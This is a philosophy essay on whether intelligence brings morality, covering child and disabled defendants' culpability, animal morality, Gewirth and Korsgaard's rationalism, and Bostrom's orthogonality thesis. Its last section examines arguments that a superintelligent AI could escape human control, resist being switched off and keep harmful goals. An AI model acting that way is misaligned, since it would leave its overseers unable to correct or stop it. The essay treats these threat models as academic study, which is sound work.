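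Understanding that an act is wrong is different from understanding a trial. A boy of 12 who breaks another child's arm may know that he did something terrible and still be unable to instruct a lawyer or weigh up a plea. That is a good reason not to put him on trial, but it doesn't show that he is not a moral agent, and his parents and teachers will still hold him responsible. The minimum age of criminal responsibility is therefore a poor guide to the age at which moral agency begins, which is probably much lower and varies with the kind of act.

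English common law courts once tried to examine the child's understanding more directly. They treated children under seven as incapable of crime, whatever the evidence. From seven to fourteen, they presumed that a child was *doli incapax*, or incapable of forming criminal intent, but the prosecution could rebut the presumption. In the rule's later form, the prosecution had to prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong and not merely naughty. Parliament raised the lower age to eight and then to ten, and in 1998 it abolished the presumption for older children.

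The presumption had the advantage of depending on what the child understood. Two children of eleven can differ greatly in their understanding, but an age limit treats them alike. However, courts had to infer a child's understanding from his behaviour. In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone describes two boys, aged nine and ten, whom courts sentenced to death for killing their companions. One had hidden himself and the other had hidden the body, which the courts took as proof that they could tell good from evil. But a child could hide a body because he expects trouble if someone finds it, without understanding why killing is wrong. A more intelligent child would hide it better, even if he understood this no better. The UN committee also objects that individual assessment leaves a great deal to the court's discretion and leads to discrimination.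 A fixed age is inaccurate too, but in a predictable way, which may be preferable for criminal punishment.

### Intellectual disability

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that executing people with intellectual disabilities violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Court reasoned that impaired intellectual capacity makes a defendant less culpable, which weakens the case for execution as retribution. The impairment also weakens the case for execution as a deterrent, because such defendants are less able to control themselves and less likely to deliberate before killing.

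In *Atkins*, the Court said that people with intellectual disabilities often know right from wrong and are competent to stand trial, and that their impairments do not exempt them from criminal punishment. It argued that those who commit murder are less to blame than other murderers, not that they lack moral agency. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, they may recognise fewer of the relevant reasons and have more difficulty acting on the ones they recognise, while still doing both well enough to be responsible.

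The Court left states to decide who counts as intellectually disabled. The medical definitions it cited require well below average intellectual functioning, significant limitations in adaptive functioning (everyday skills such as communication and looking after oneself), and onset before age 18. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court wrote that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number" and struck down Florida's rule that nobody with an IQ above 70 qualified.

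The trouble with Florida's rule is partly mathematical. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.97, which means that 97% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is error. The standard error of measurement, the typical amount by which a score misses a person's true level, is then:

15 × √(1 − 0.97) ≈ 2.6 points

A 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 5 points, in each direction, so a score of 70 is compatible with a true level anywhere from about 65 to 75. Under Florida's rule, a man who scored 71 could not present other evidence of his disability, although a retest might easily have put him at 69. After *Hall*, states must take the error into account and let a defendant who scores 75 or below present evidence about his adaptive functioning.

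The Supreme Court has not said what courts should do when someone has taken several IQ tests. Joseph Clifton Smith, convicted in Alabama of a 1997 murder, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. His lawyers said that at the time of the crime he did maths at a kindergarten level and read at a fourth-grade level (Associated Press, *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama’s bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*, 2026). The federal district court called his intellectual functioning a "close case", also considered his adaptive functioning, and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed, and Alabama asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

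On May 21, 2026, after hearing arguments, the Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* by five votes to four as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have agreed to hear the case. The lower court's decision stands, so Alabama may not execute Smith, but the question of how courts should weigh multiple IQ scores remains open. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the parties agreed there was no single correct method.

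The choice of method could matter a great deal. Smith's average score is 74.6. If each test had a standard error of 2.6 and the errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 2.6/√5, or about 1.2, and a 95% range of roughly 72 to 77, which is above 70. But if a court starts from his lowest score, 72, and subtracts one standard error, which the tester took to be 3 points, it gets 69. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito called that approach "flagrantly unsound". His objection has some statistical merit, because the lowest of five scores is more likely than the others to have been lowered by bad luck. However, the appeals court denied having relied on the lowest score alone. Averaging reduces errors that vary from one test to the next, but not errors that affect all of them. And no calculation can show that a murderer becomes culpable enough to execute at a score of 70.

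Under *Atkins*, offenders with low intelligence are less to blame because their judgement and self-control are reduced, and low intelligence is evidence of that. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wanted to overrule *Atkins*, wrote that Smith had tried to convince courts "that he is not intelligent enough to be executed" (Fritze, 2026, *Divided Supreme Court decision bars Alabama from executing an inmate*). This wording makes the rule sound absurd, as though intelligence itself deserved punishment. Smith's murder conviction stands. The dispute was about how severely Alabama could punish him, and either answer treated him as responsible.

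Drawing a line does not ensure that courts apply it consistently. In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* that he is likely to be executed even though experts for both sides had found him ineligible.

American law also requires some understanding at the time of the punishment. In *Panetti v. Quarterman* (2007), which concerned mental illness, the Supreme Court held that a state may not execute a prisoner who cannot rationally understand why it is executing him. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), it added that a state may execute a prisoner who has forgotten his crime if he still understands the link between the crime and the penalty. A person can therefore be fully responsible for a murder and later lose the ability to understand that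 he is being punished for it.

### Animals

It seems possible to act for a moral reason without being responsible for the act. For example, a child might comfort a crying friend because he is sad, even though she is too young to answer for what she does. The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that many animals act for moral reasons without being responsible, and he calls beings that can do this *moral subjects*.

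In an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Rowlands describes a dog in Chile that ran into traffic and dragged an unconscious companion to the side of the road. He also describes a rhesus monkey that refused food for twelve days because taking it would have given another monkey an electric shock. Most philosophers deny that these animals acted morally. Rowlands blames this on an "intellectualist" tradition, including both Kant and Aristotle, according to which a being acts morally only if it can think about what it is doing in moral terms.

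In his 2012 book *Can Animals Be Moral?*, Mark Rowlands argues that thinking about one's motives does not provide the control that intellectualists say it does. They say that an animal is at the mercy of its motives, whereas a person can step back and judge hers. But a person might equally be at the mercy of her judgements about her motives. If she does not control her motives, it is not clear how judging them would give her control. This is a serious challenge, though the ability to judge one's motives does make one practical difference. A person who can examine her motives can change in response to someone else's criticism of them, which a dog cannot do.

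In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason published an experiment in *Science* that tested whether rats would help one another. They housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then trapped one rat of each pair in a clear tube in the middle of an arena and let the other roam. The free rat could open the tube's door from outside, though nobody had trained it to. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open the door. When the tube was empty or held a toy rat, only 5 of 40 did. When a second tube contained chocolate chips, the free rats typically opened both and left some chocolate for their companions.

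To test whether the rats only wanted company, the experimenters had the door release the trapped rat into a separate area, and the free rats kept opening it. But these rats had already learned that opening the door led to a reunion. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues reported that rats without this experience did not learn to free a companion into a separate compartment, and concluded that a desire for social contact could explain the behaviour. A person can also rescue a friend partly because she would miss him. The experiment shows that rats will work to free a companion, but it doesn't settle why.

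Tom Sorell, a philosopher who doubts that animals act morally, thinks that whether an act is moral depends on the reason for it. If I drag you out of the line of fire, I act morally if I do it because your life is valuable, but not if I do it so that I can shoot you myself and collect a hitman's reward, even though an observer would see the same rescue. Sorell denies that he is an intellectualist, because the agent need not be able to put the reason into words. But the reason must be connected to well-being, and many different agents must be able to recognise its force. He compares animals to a five-year-old whose scribbles happen to look like a proof in formal logic. Unless the child shows some understanding of logic, we have no basis for saying that he has proved anything.

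Sorell does suggest a test. If the monkey refuses food no matter which other monkey would receive the shock, that is evidence of something like solidarity. If its refusal depends on which monkey or which food is involved, something else may be going on. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tried a version of this test with rats in 2014. The rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain, unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. By Sorell's standard, this counts against the moral interpretation. But people are often partial too. A soldier who would risk his life only for his own side may still drag a comrade to safety because the comrade is in danger. The rats' partiality could mean that they respond to only some rats' distress, as Tony responds to everyone's pain except yours.

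Sorell also asks how Rowlands can rule out deflationary explanations, such as the theory that animals help those who share their genes. Even if evolution explains why parents love their children, the parents still feed them because the children are hungry, so this theory is less of a threat than it appears. Explanations based on what the animal itself wants, such as company, are stronger rivals.

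If Rowlands is right, acting for a moral reason requires much less intelligence than being morally responsible for one's actions. A rat might free its companion out of something like concern, but it cannot consider whether it ought to have acted sooner. Seven of the thirty rats in the 2011 experiment never learned to open the door, and nobody thinks they wronged the trapped rats.

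## The argument that reason alone leads to morality

Moral rationalists are interested in beings that can ask what they ought to do, which a rat that frees its companion can't. They hold that any being who asks this and makes no mistakes in answering will conclude that it ought to be moral. If they are right, a perfectly rational being could not study moral principles without accepting that it ought to follow them.

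### Socrates and Kant

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly chooses the worse of two options. People who seem to do so have misjudged the options, because a pleasure close at hand looks bigger than it is, just as a nearby object does. On this view, wrongdoing is an error of judgment, and someone who reasoned better would do less of it.

This argument rules out the case of a woman who reads her mystery novel while knowing that she should get back to her conference paper. It also requires wrongdoing to be bad for the wrongdoer. Plato defends that claim in the *Republic*, where Socrates concludes that the just man is happy and the unjust man miserable. If wrongdoing were not bad for the wrongdoer, measuring perfectly might only make a swindler better at swindling.

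Kant argues from reason to morality without appealing to happiness. He thinks a rational being acts on principles, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to pay it back". A principle whose authority came from a particular desire would bind only people who had that desire. A principle that binds every rational being therefore can't depend on particular desires, and Kant concludes that it can only require them to act on principles they could will everyone to follow. The false promise fails this test because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, so nobody would lend the money.

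Capps and Pattinson, in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism*, distinguish two versions of ethical rationalism. The weak version holds that anyone who already believes in moral obligations must accept a given moral principle. The strong version, which they attribute to Kant, holds that any rational being with a will must accept it, whatever that being thinks of morality. Only the strong version implies that someone indifferent to morality is reasoning badly.

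An egoist can consistently follow the principle of serving her own interests, and can even admit that other people have the same reason to serve theirs. Kant has to show that she must also be willing for them to do so, and it is hard to see how he does. He may have had doubts himself, since three years after the *Groundwork* he called our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason", which we cannot derive from anything more basic.

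### Gewirth's seven steps

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do better in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He starts from what anyone who acts must already accept. The argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains in detail, goes roughly as follows:

1. I act for a purpose.
2. I regard my purpose as good.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to pursue them successfully.
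4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent has the same right.

Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by one's own informed and unforced choice. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health and food. The middle level consists of whatever keeps a person's ability to act from shrinking, such as not being robbed or lied to. The highest level includes things that expand that ability, such as education.

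Gewirth claims that every agent must *think* that agents have rights, or else contradict herself. He does not claim to prove that they do. He limits his claim this way to avoid deriving an "ought" from bare facts about what agents need. He thinks the limit makes no practical difference, because a rational agent ought to do whatever she is logically bound to accept that she ought to do.

Suppose a thief picks the lock of a flat and takes a laptop because she wants the money and thinks it worth having. To steal the laptop, or do almost anything else, she has to be alive and out of prison, and her life will be harder if people keep taking her belongings. Gewirth argues that she therefore has to claim a right to these things, because she has purposes to pursue. But the owner of the laptop has purposes too, so he has the same right. By stealing the laptop, she violates that right and denies him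 something she has to claim for herself.

In the second step, Gewirth means only that the agent finds her purpose worth achieving by some standard, which need not be moral or even sensible. The step therefore allows for the fact that people often do things they think are bad. Deryck Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, requires even less than Gewirth, only a positive attitude strong enough to make the agent act. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing he wouldn't has that attitude. This weaker requirement makes the second step safe, but it also gives less support to the later steps, because one person's desire for a cigarette gives no one else a reason to let him have it.

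The third step is hard to deny, at least for life and a minimum of freedom. But the thief might care less about the general conditions of action than about the things she needs tonight, such as lockpicks. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that nobody is only a rational agent. Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, replies that a prudent person knows her purposes may change, so she will want to protect her ability to pursue whatever she wants in ten years' time. This is a good answer for anyone who expects to have a future and cares about it.

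The "must" in the fourth step has a similar limit. Beyleveld grants that an agent can damage her ability to act or even end her life without contradicting herself, provided she understands and accepts what she is giving up. So the thief must have freedom and well-being unless she is willing to do without them, which few people are.

### From needing something to having a right to it

The argument has a problem at its fifth step. The thief wants the police to leave her alone, perhaps more than she wants anything else, but she need not think they owe it to her. She could regard them as a farmer regards hail, which he tries to avoid but doesn't accuse of breaking a duty to him.

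Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, argues that this attitude is contradictory. Suppose the thief says that she must have freedom and well-being but denies that she has any right to them. Then she has to deny that other people ought to refrain from interfering with them, so she has to accept that they may interfere. But if they may interfere, it is permissible for her not to have freedom and well-being, which contradicts her claim that she must have them.

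This is a contradiction only if "must" and "may" refer to the same standard. A club, for example, can require ties even though the law lets its members wear what they like. Martin Golding, a critic of Gewirth, thought that "must" expresses a practical need while "may" expresses a moral permission, in which case the two statements are compatible. Gewirth answered that both refer to the agent's own requirements for acting.

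That restores the contradiction but makes the conclusion much weaker. By the standard of the thief's own needs, the police may not lock her up, but this means only that her needs count against it. A chess player who wants to win must protect her king, so by the standard of her winning, her opponent's attack on it is unacceptable. She doesn't conclude that he owes it to her to stop. A defender of Gewirth could reply that people can give up chess but can't act without any freedom at all. This shows how badly the thief needs her freedom, but not that anyone else has a duty to respect it.

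Golding also suggested that an amoralist, someone who rejects all moral considerations, could refuse to use the language of rights, neither claiming a right nor denying that she has one. Gewirth had already raised this objection against himself. He admitted that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without all such concepts, but argued that she can't. If doing X is the only way to save her life, she must accept that she ought to do X. It follows, he says, that she ought to be free to do X, and therefore that other people ought not to stop her. Since she needs their restraint to remain an agent, she must regard it as something they owe her, which amounts to claiming a right.

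An ancient puzzle about two shipwrecked sailors shows what is wrong with Gewirth's argument. They are swimming towards a plank that can hold only one of them. Each ought to grab it to save his own life. If Gewirth is right, each must also think that the other ought to let him have it. But each can see that the other has exactly the same reason to grab the plank, so although he must want the other to hold back, he doesn't have to believe that the other *ought* to.

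R. M. Hare made a related objection. He said that if other people "prudentially ought" to leave an agent alone, this must mean that doing so is in their interest, and it might not be. Gewirth replied that Hare had misplaced the adverb. The agent, thinking prudentially, says that other people ought to leave her alone. This clarifies that the demand is based on her interests, but it still gives other people no reason to comply.

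Bauhn instead thinks their reason comes from the role of an agent in general. He argues that every prudent agent has to identify with this role, and that an agent in it must recognise that everyone who fills it has the same rights. But the thief took on the role only out of concern for her own future. She can protect her ability to pursue whatever she might come to want without caring whether her neighbour gets anything he wants.

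The last two steps are easier to defend if we grant the fifth. The thief might say that she has her right because she is cleverer than her victims. She would then have to accept that she'd lose it if a head injury made her less clever, but the fifth step was supposed to show that every agent must claim the right, clever or not. Capps and Pattinson call this argument "crucial" to the whole proof. Gewirth adds that although people differ in how well they can act, they don't differ in the degree to which they have purposes they want to fulfil. Agency is therefore like being inside Rawls's circle, and a genius has no more of the right than any other agent.

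A shrewder thief would say that her purposes matter because they are *hers*. Unlike her cleverness, that is something she couldn't lose. Consistency then requires her to admit that every other agent can say the same about his own purposes, but it doesn't require her to give way to him.

The problem is that the argument needs "right" to mean two different things. A right could be a demand that an agent makes for her own sake. The thief can hardly avoid making such demands, but it follows only that everyone else makes them too. James Sterba objected on these grounds that the argument ends with each person looking after her own freedom and well-being. A right could also be something that other people have a duty to respect. The seventh step would then establish morality, but the thief could accept the first four steps without claiming such a right.

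### Beyleveld's defence

Beyleveld has defended Gewirth's argument for decades. Beyleveld (1991) classified all the criticisms of it and tested them against his own reconstruction. In 2011 he added an argument that he believed refuted "all scepticism" about the step to rights.

The argument concerns two agents, Albert and Brenda. Albert already accepts that he ought to defend his own freedom and well-being, unless he is willing to lose them. If he also happens to be completely impartial, he treats Brenda's need for these things as though it were his own. He must then accept that he ought to act in her interests, in accordance with her will, which means that she has rights against him. But impartiality only gave him the same attitude to Brenda's needs that he already had to his own. Beyleveld therefore concludes that Albert must already have believed that he had rights himself.

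This argument is ingenious, but I don't think its last step follows, because it changes who has the duty. Before Albert becomes impartial, he thinks that *Albert* ought to protect Albert's needs. Afterwards, he thinks that *Albert* ought to protect Brenda's needs as well. Neither thought is about what Brenda ought to do. Moving from her case back to his own therefore gives us only his original duty to look after himself.

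The argument still has some force, as a weak form of rationalism, for people who are already committed to impartiality. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. Beyleveld argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept that human agents have rights to whatever they need to act at all, since it would be insincere to grant someone a right while denying her the means of exercising it.

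Gewirth's argument may also have some force against real thieves. Most of them would think they had been wronged if someone broke into their homes. A thief who thinks this is claiming a right, and she will struggle to explain why her victims lack it. The argument shows that she is inconsistent. It has no force against a thief who would buy a better lock but would not think she had been wronged.

### Korsgaard and the shmagent

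Christine Korsgaard, another Kantian philosopher, thinks Gewirth's mistake was to treat reasons as private. If my reasons are reasons only for me, no argument can turn them into reasons for you.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard observes that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. They answer by relying on some idea of who they are, such as a parent or a doctor, which makes some actions worth doing and others unthinkable. A person can abandon any one of these identities, but she can't stop being a creature who needs one to have reasons at all. Korsgaard argues that a person who takes any of her reasons seriously must therefore value this feature of herself, which Korsgaard calls her humanity.

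So far the agent has to value only her own humanity. To extend the argument to other people, Korsgaard appeals to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could understand. She thinks reasons are public in the same way as meanings. When a student and a teacher try to arrange a meeting, each takes account of the other's commitments, and they look for a time that suits them both. Similarly, if I am tormenting a stranger and he asks how I would like it if someone did that to me, I can't hear his words as mere noise. I realise that I would resent it and would think my tormentor had a reason to stop. I then have to admit that I have the same reason.

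This describes well how decent people talk to each other, but Wittgenstein's argument supports at most the claim that other people can understand our reasons, not that our reasons are also reasons for them. A poker player knows why her opponent hides his cards, but that gives her no reason to help him hide them. Beyleveld also rejects Korsgaard's use of the argument as "misdirected and unnecessary", and says that Gewirth never assumed that reasons were private.

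Korsgaard later focused more on action itself, in lectures that became *Self-Constitution* (2009). She argues that a person acts only if she unifies herself into a single agent, instead of letting her strongest desire move her, and that this requires following Kant's principle. Philosophers call this kind of view constitutivism because it derives norms from what makes something an action or an agent.

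David Enoch replied in 2006 by imagining a "shmagent", who does things that look just like actions but lack whatever aim Korsgaard says all actions must have. If she tells the shmagent that he isn't really acting, he can say that he is happy with "shmactions". Chess has rules that anyone playing it must follow, but those rules give us no reason to play chess instead of a slightly different game. Enoch thinks the rules of agency likewise have no authority unless we have some reason to be agents.

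Many constitutivists answer that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Anyone who asks "why should I be an agent?" is already looking for a reason to do something, which is what agents do. Enoch objects that someone trapped in a game may still have no reason to care about playing it well. Others deny that the question needs an answer. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems right, since hunger gives me a reason to eat even though I have no particular reason to be a creature that gets hungry. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. Beyleveld's *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments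 from Agential Self-Understanding* defends Gewirth's method by treating the moral principle as something an agent must accept to understand herself as an agent.

So constitutivism may well survive the shmagent objection. The thief is a harder case. She plans the burglary, resists distractions and carries it out, so she is an agent by any ordinary standard. If the norms of agency are so modest that everyone who acts satisfies them, she satisfies them while stealing the laptop. If they are demanding enough to rule out theft, she can fall short of them and still do everything she wants. Korsgaard says that bad actions are defective in the way a house with a leaking roof is defective. But a leaking roof is a problem for the people who live under it, while the thief's defect needn't cause her any trouble, and she may not see why she should repair it.

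### Discovering moral truths

One could instead be a moral realist and hold that moral truths exist for us to discover, rather than trying to derive morality from agency. A review of Bernard Williams's work in The New York Review of Books distinguishes this view from the approach of Kant and his successors. Realists think the way the world is makes moral claims true or false, while Kantians think rational agents are committed to moral claims just by being rational agents. If the realists are right, great intelligence seems well suited to finding moral truths.

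But discovering moral truths might not change what the discoverer does. A thief who becomes convinced that stealing is wrong might stop, or she might feel no motivation to stop. According to *motivational internalism*, the second outcome is impossible, because anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. *Externalists* say that the motivation comes from elsewhere, such as a separate desire to do what is right, which most people have but a person could lack.

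Michael Smith argues for a kind of internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). If you convince a good person that he ought to vote for a different party, you expect him to want to vote for it. Externalists can explain this by saying that he already wanted to do whatever was right. Smith finds that explanation unattractive, because a good person cares directly about his children or about justice, not merely about doing whatever is right. His argument is persuasive about good people, but less so about everyone who makes a moral judgement.

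Depression makes the simple version of internalism hard to believe. A depressed man may still know that he ought to phone his sick mother but have no wish to. Smith allows for this by saying that a moral judgement motivates a person *if she is practically rational*, and depression can interfere with practical rationality. Motivation then depends on being practically rational as well as on discovering the truth.

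Even strict internalism, which holds that nobody can judge stealing to be wrong without having some motivation not to steal, would not show that intelligence is enough. On this view, a brilliant thief who has no such motivation has not judged stealing to be wrong, though she may still be able to predict which acts other people call wrong and explain their reasons better than they can. This leaves open whether intelligence can produce moral judgement at all. Any motivation it did produce might also be weak. Judge Kaplan thought that Bankman-Fried knew his fraud was wrong, and internalists can agree, provided they add that he felt some small reluctance that his other motives outweighed.

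Gewirth wrote in 1956 that "reason of itself moves nothing," and Bauhn takes him to mean that reason needs certain emotions. More than forty years later, Gewirth said that motivation is internal to reason, so that a rational person is motivated to act as reason requires. The two remarks are compatible if being rational includes caring about one's purposes and what they commit one to.

Being rational in this sense takes much more than skill at solving problems. Beyleveld requires an agent to be able to ask what she is permitted to do, and to pursue purposes she has chosen. A chess program can find excellent moves without any ability to judge whether winning is worthwhile. A far more capable system might design medicines or plan bank robberies in the same way, and Gewirth's argument would not apply to it even if every step were sound. If Hume was right that reason can only serve ends that come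 from elsewhere, more intelligence would not change this.

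## The argument that intelligence can serve any goal

David Hume held that reason cannot give anyone a goal. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he describes reason as the ability to discover what is true or false. He argues that a desire is neither, because it does not represent the world, so reason can correct only the beliefs that accompany it. A man who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste good will stop wanting it once someone convinces him that it is sour. But if he has all his facts right and would still rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, Hume says that his preference is not contrary to reason.

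Hume also held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone who learns that a bridge is about to collapse will warn the driver on it only if she already wants him to live, or wants something else that a warning would bring about. If Hume was right on both points, a being could learn everything and still want whatever it wanted at the start.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applied a similar idea to artificial minds. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could exist alongside more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand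 on the island of Boracay, and another whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He says "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, motivate people by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motive, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming such a belief. Bostrom also discusses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday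 over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be intelligent. For example, he could be very good at arranging his dental appointments so that they all fall on Tuesdays.

This defence makes the thesis less controversial than it sounds. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. The thesis would still hold if an agent could be excellent at planning but lack whatever it takes to understand those facts. Gewirth and Korsgaard could agree, because they argue that a fully *rational* agent would be moral, and neither denies that immoral people can plan.

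Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a slightly narrower version in 2013. He claimed that for any goal there could be a highly intelligent agent with that goal, except for goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for it to use. One of his arguments starts with a machine that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. An agent of ordinary intelligence that wants paperclips could suggest plans to the machine, have it predict how many paperclips each would produce, and pick the best. The agent and the machine together would be a highly intelligent producer of paperclips. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to say that such a machine is impossible, or that it would work only for agents with the right goals.

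Torturers are often good at predicting suffering, but this does not make them care about their victims. A critic who claims that a machine able to predict so much would come to care about the people its answers might harm, and would refuse to help, would therefore have to explain how predicting suffering produces concern about it.

The thesis is only about which agents are possible, not about whether intelligent agents usually have bad goals or whether intelligence and good conduct are related among actual agents. Similarly, it is possible to own a yacht and be poor, but few yacht owners are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility but then rely on a much stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom acknowledges the limit in a footnote to his paper, where he says the thesis does not imply that it would be easy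 to give a superintelligent machine any goal we liked, even if we knew how to make it intelligent.

### Scoring success, whatever the reward

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

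The terms are as follows:

- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
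- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts for 1/1,024 and one of 12 bits for 1/4,096.

An agent therefore gets a high score by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one complicated environment and is useless elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

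The formula does not depend on what the rewards are for. Suppose an agent treats a patient in two environments. The first gives a reward of 1 if the patient recovers, and the second gives 1 if the patient dies. The two programs are almost the same, so assume that both have a complexity of 10 bits. An agent that always cures the patient scores 1/1,024 from the pair, and so does an agent that always kills the patient. An agent that works out which outcome is rewarded and then produces it scores nearly twice as much, so the measure ranks it above both.

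Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not favour good ends, but this does not quite prove Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The agent that scores highest on their measure is one that pursues reward. A machine devoted to making paperclips would lose points wherever the reward was for something else, and so would a machine devoted to healing.

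The formula also has technical problems. K can be approximated but not computed exactly. Its value depends on a "reference machine", which is roughly the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter say that the choice of machine makes little difference as long as the machine is reasonable, but *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice highly nontrivial. One could pick a language in which environments that reward kindness have unusually short programs, so that kind agents score well, but this would build a moral preference into the measure.

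A smaller example shows how an agent's ends and its reasoning can come apart. Suppose an agent chooses among three options, each of which gives a payoff to the agent and a payoff to somebody else. It picks the option with the highest value of

own payoff + k × other's payoff

where k is how much it cares about the other person.

| Option | Payoffs (own, other's) | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 0 | Value at k = −1 |
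|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4) | **8** | 4 | 0 |
| B | (5, 0) | 5 | **5** | 5 |
| C | (3, −6) | −3 | 3 | **9** |

At k = 1 the agent is considerate and picks A. At k = 0 it is selfish and picks B. At k = −1 it is spiteful and picks C, giving up 2 of its own points so that the other person loses 6. All three agents do the same arithmetic, and none makes a mistake. The choice changes only at k = 1/4, where A and B tie, and at k = −1/3, where B and C tie.

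More intelligence would help all three agents in the same way, by revealing options they had overlooked or payoffs they had misjudged. A spiteful agent not intelligent enough to think of C would choose B and do no harm. The example holds k fixed while the agent reasons, but critics of the orthogonality thesis deny that a sufficiently intelligent agent would keep k unchanged.

### Would a superintelligent agent reconsider its goals?

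The best-known use of the thesis is in an argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the argument two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true but concern different kinds of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. The first premise is about general intelligence, which matches or exceeds ours in nearly everything we do, including thinking about whether our goals are good.

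Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who may realise that it is better to lose this battle in order to win the war. A chess program stays inside the game, like the soldier. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game, for example by realising that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of this could not also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They suspect that people who fear such machines have arbitrarily decided which thoughts a machine could have.

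In reply, Häggström (2021) agrees in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligent machine could think about its goals, but says it would rarely change them. Suppose a machine devoted to making paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching to ecosystems is usually a very bad choice.

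There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a paperclip-maximizing machine that meets a more powerful one. The more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The first machine should then change its goal, because doing so produces more paperclips. Bostrom lists other cases, such as an agent that makes itself value keeping its promises so that others will trust it in a deal. In all these cases the agent changes its goal to serve the old one, not because of the moral insight that Müller and Cannon had in mind.

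Häggström answers the charge that the line is arbitrary by arguing that intelligence also keeps us from believing falsehoods. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" just means "better for winning at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins stays the same, and a superintelligent player would see that. But people don't mean this by "better" when they argue about promises, and a superintelligent player would surely know what they do mean. Häggström's stronger point is that the player could know this and still ask why it should care.

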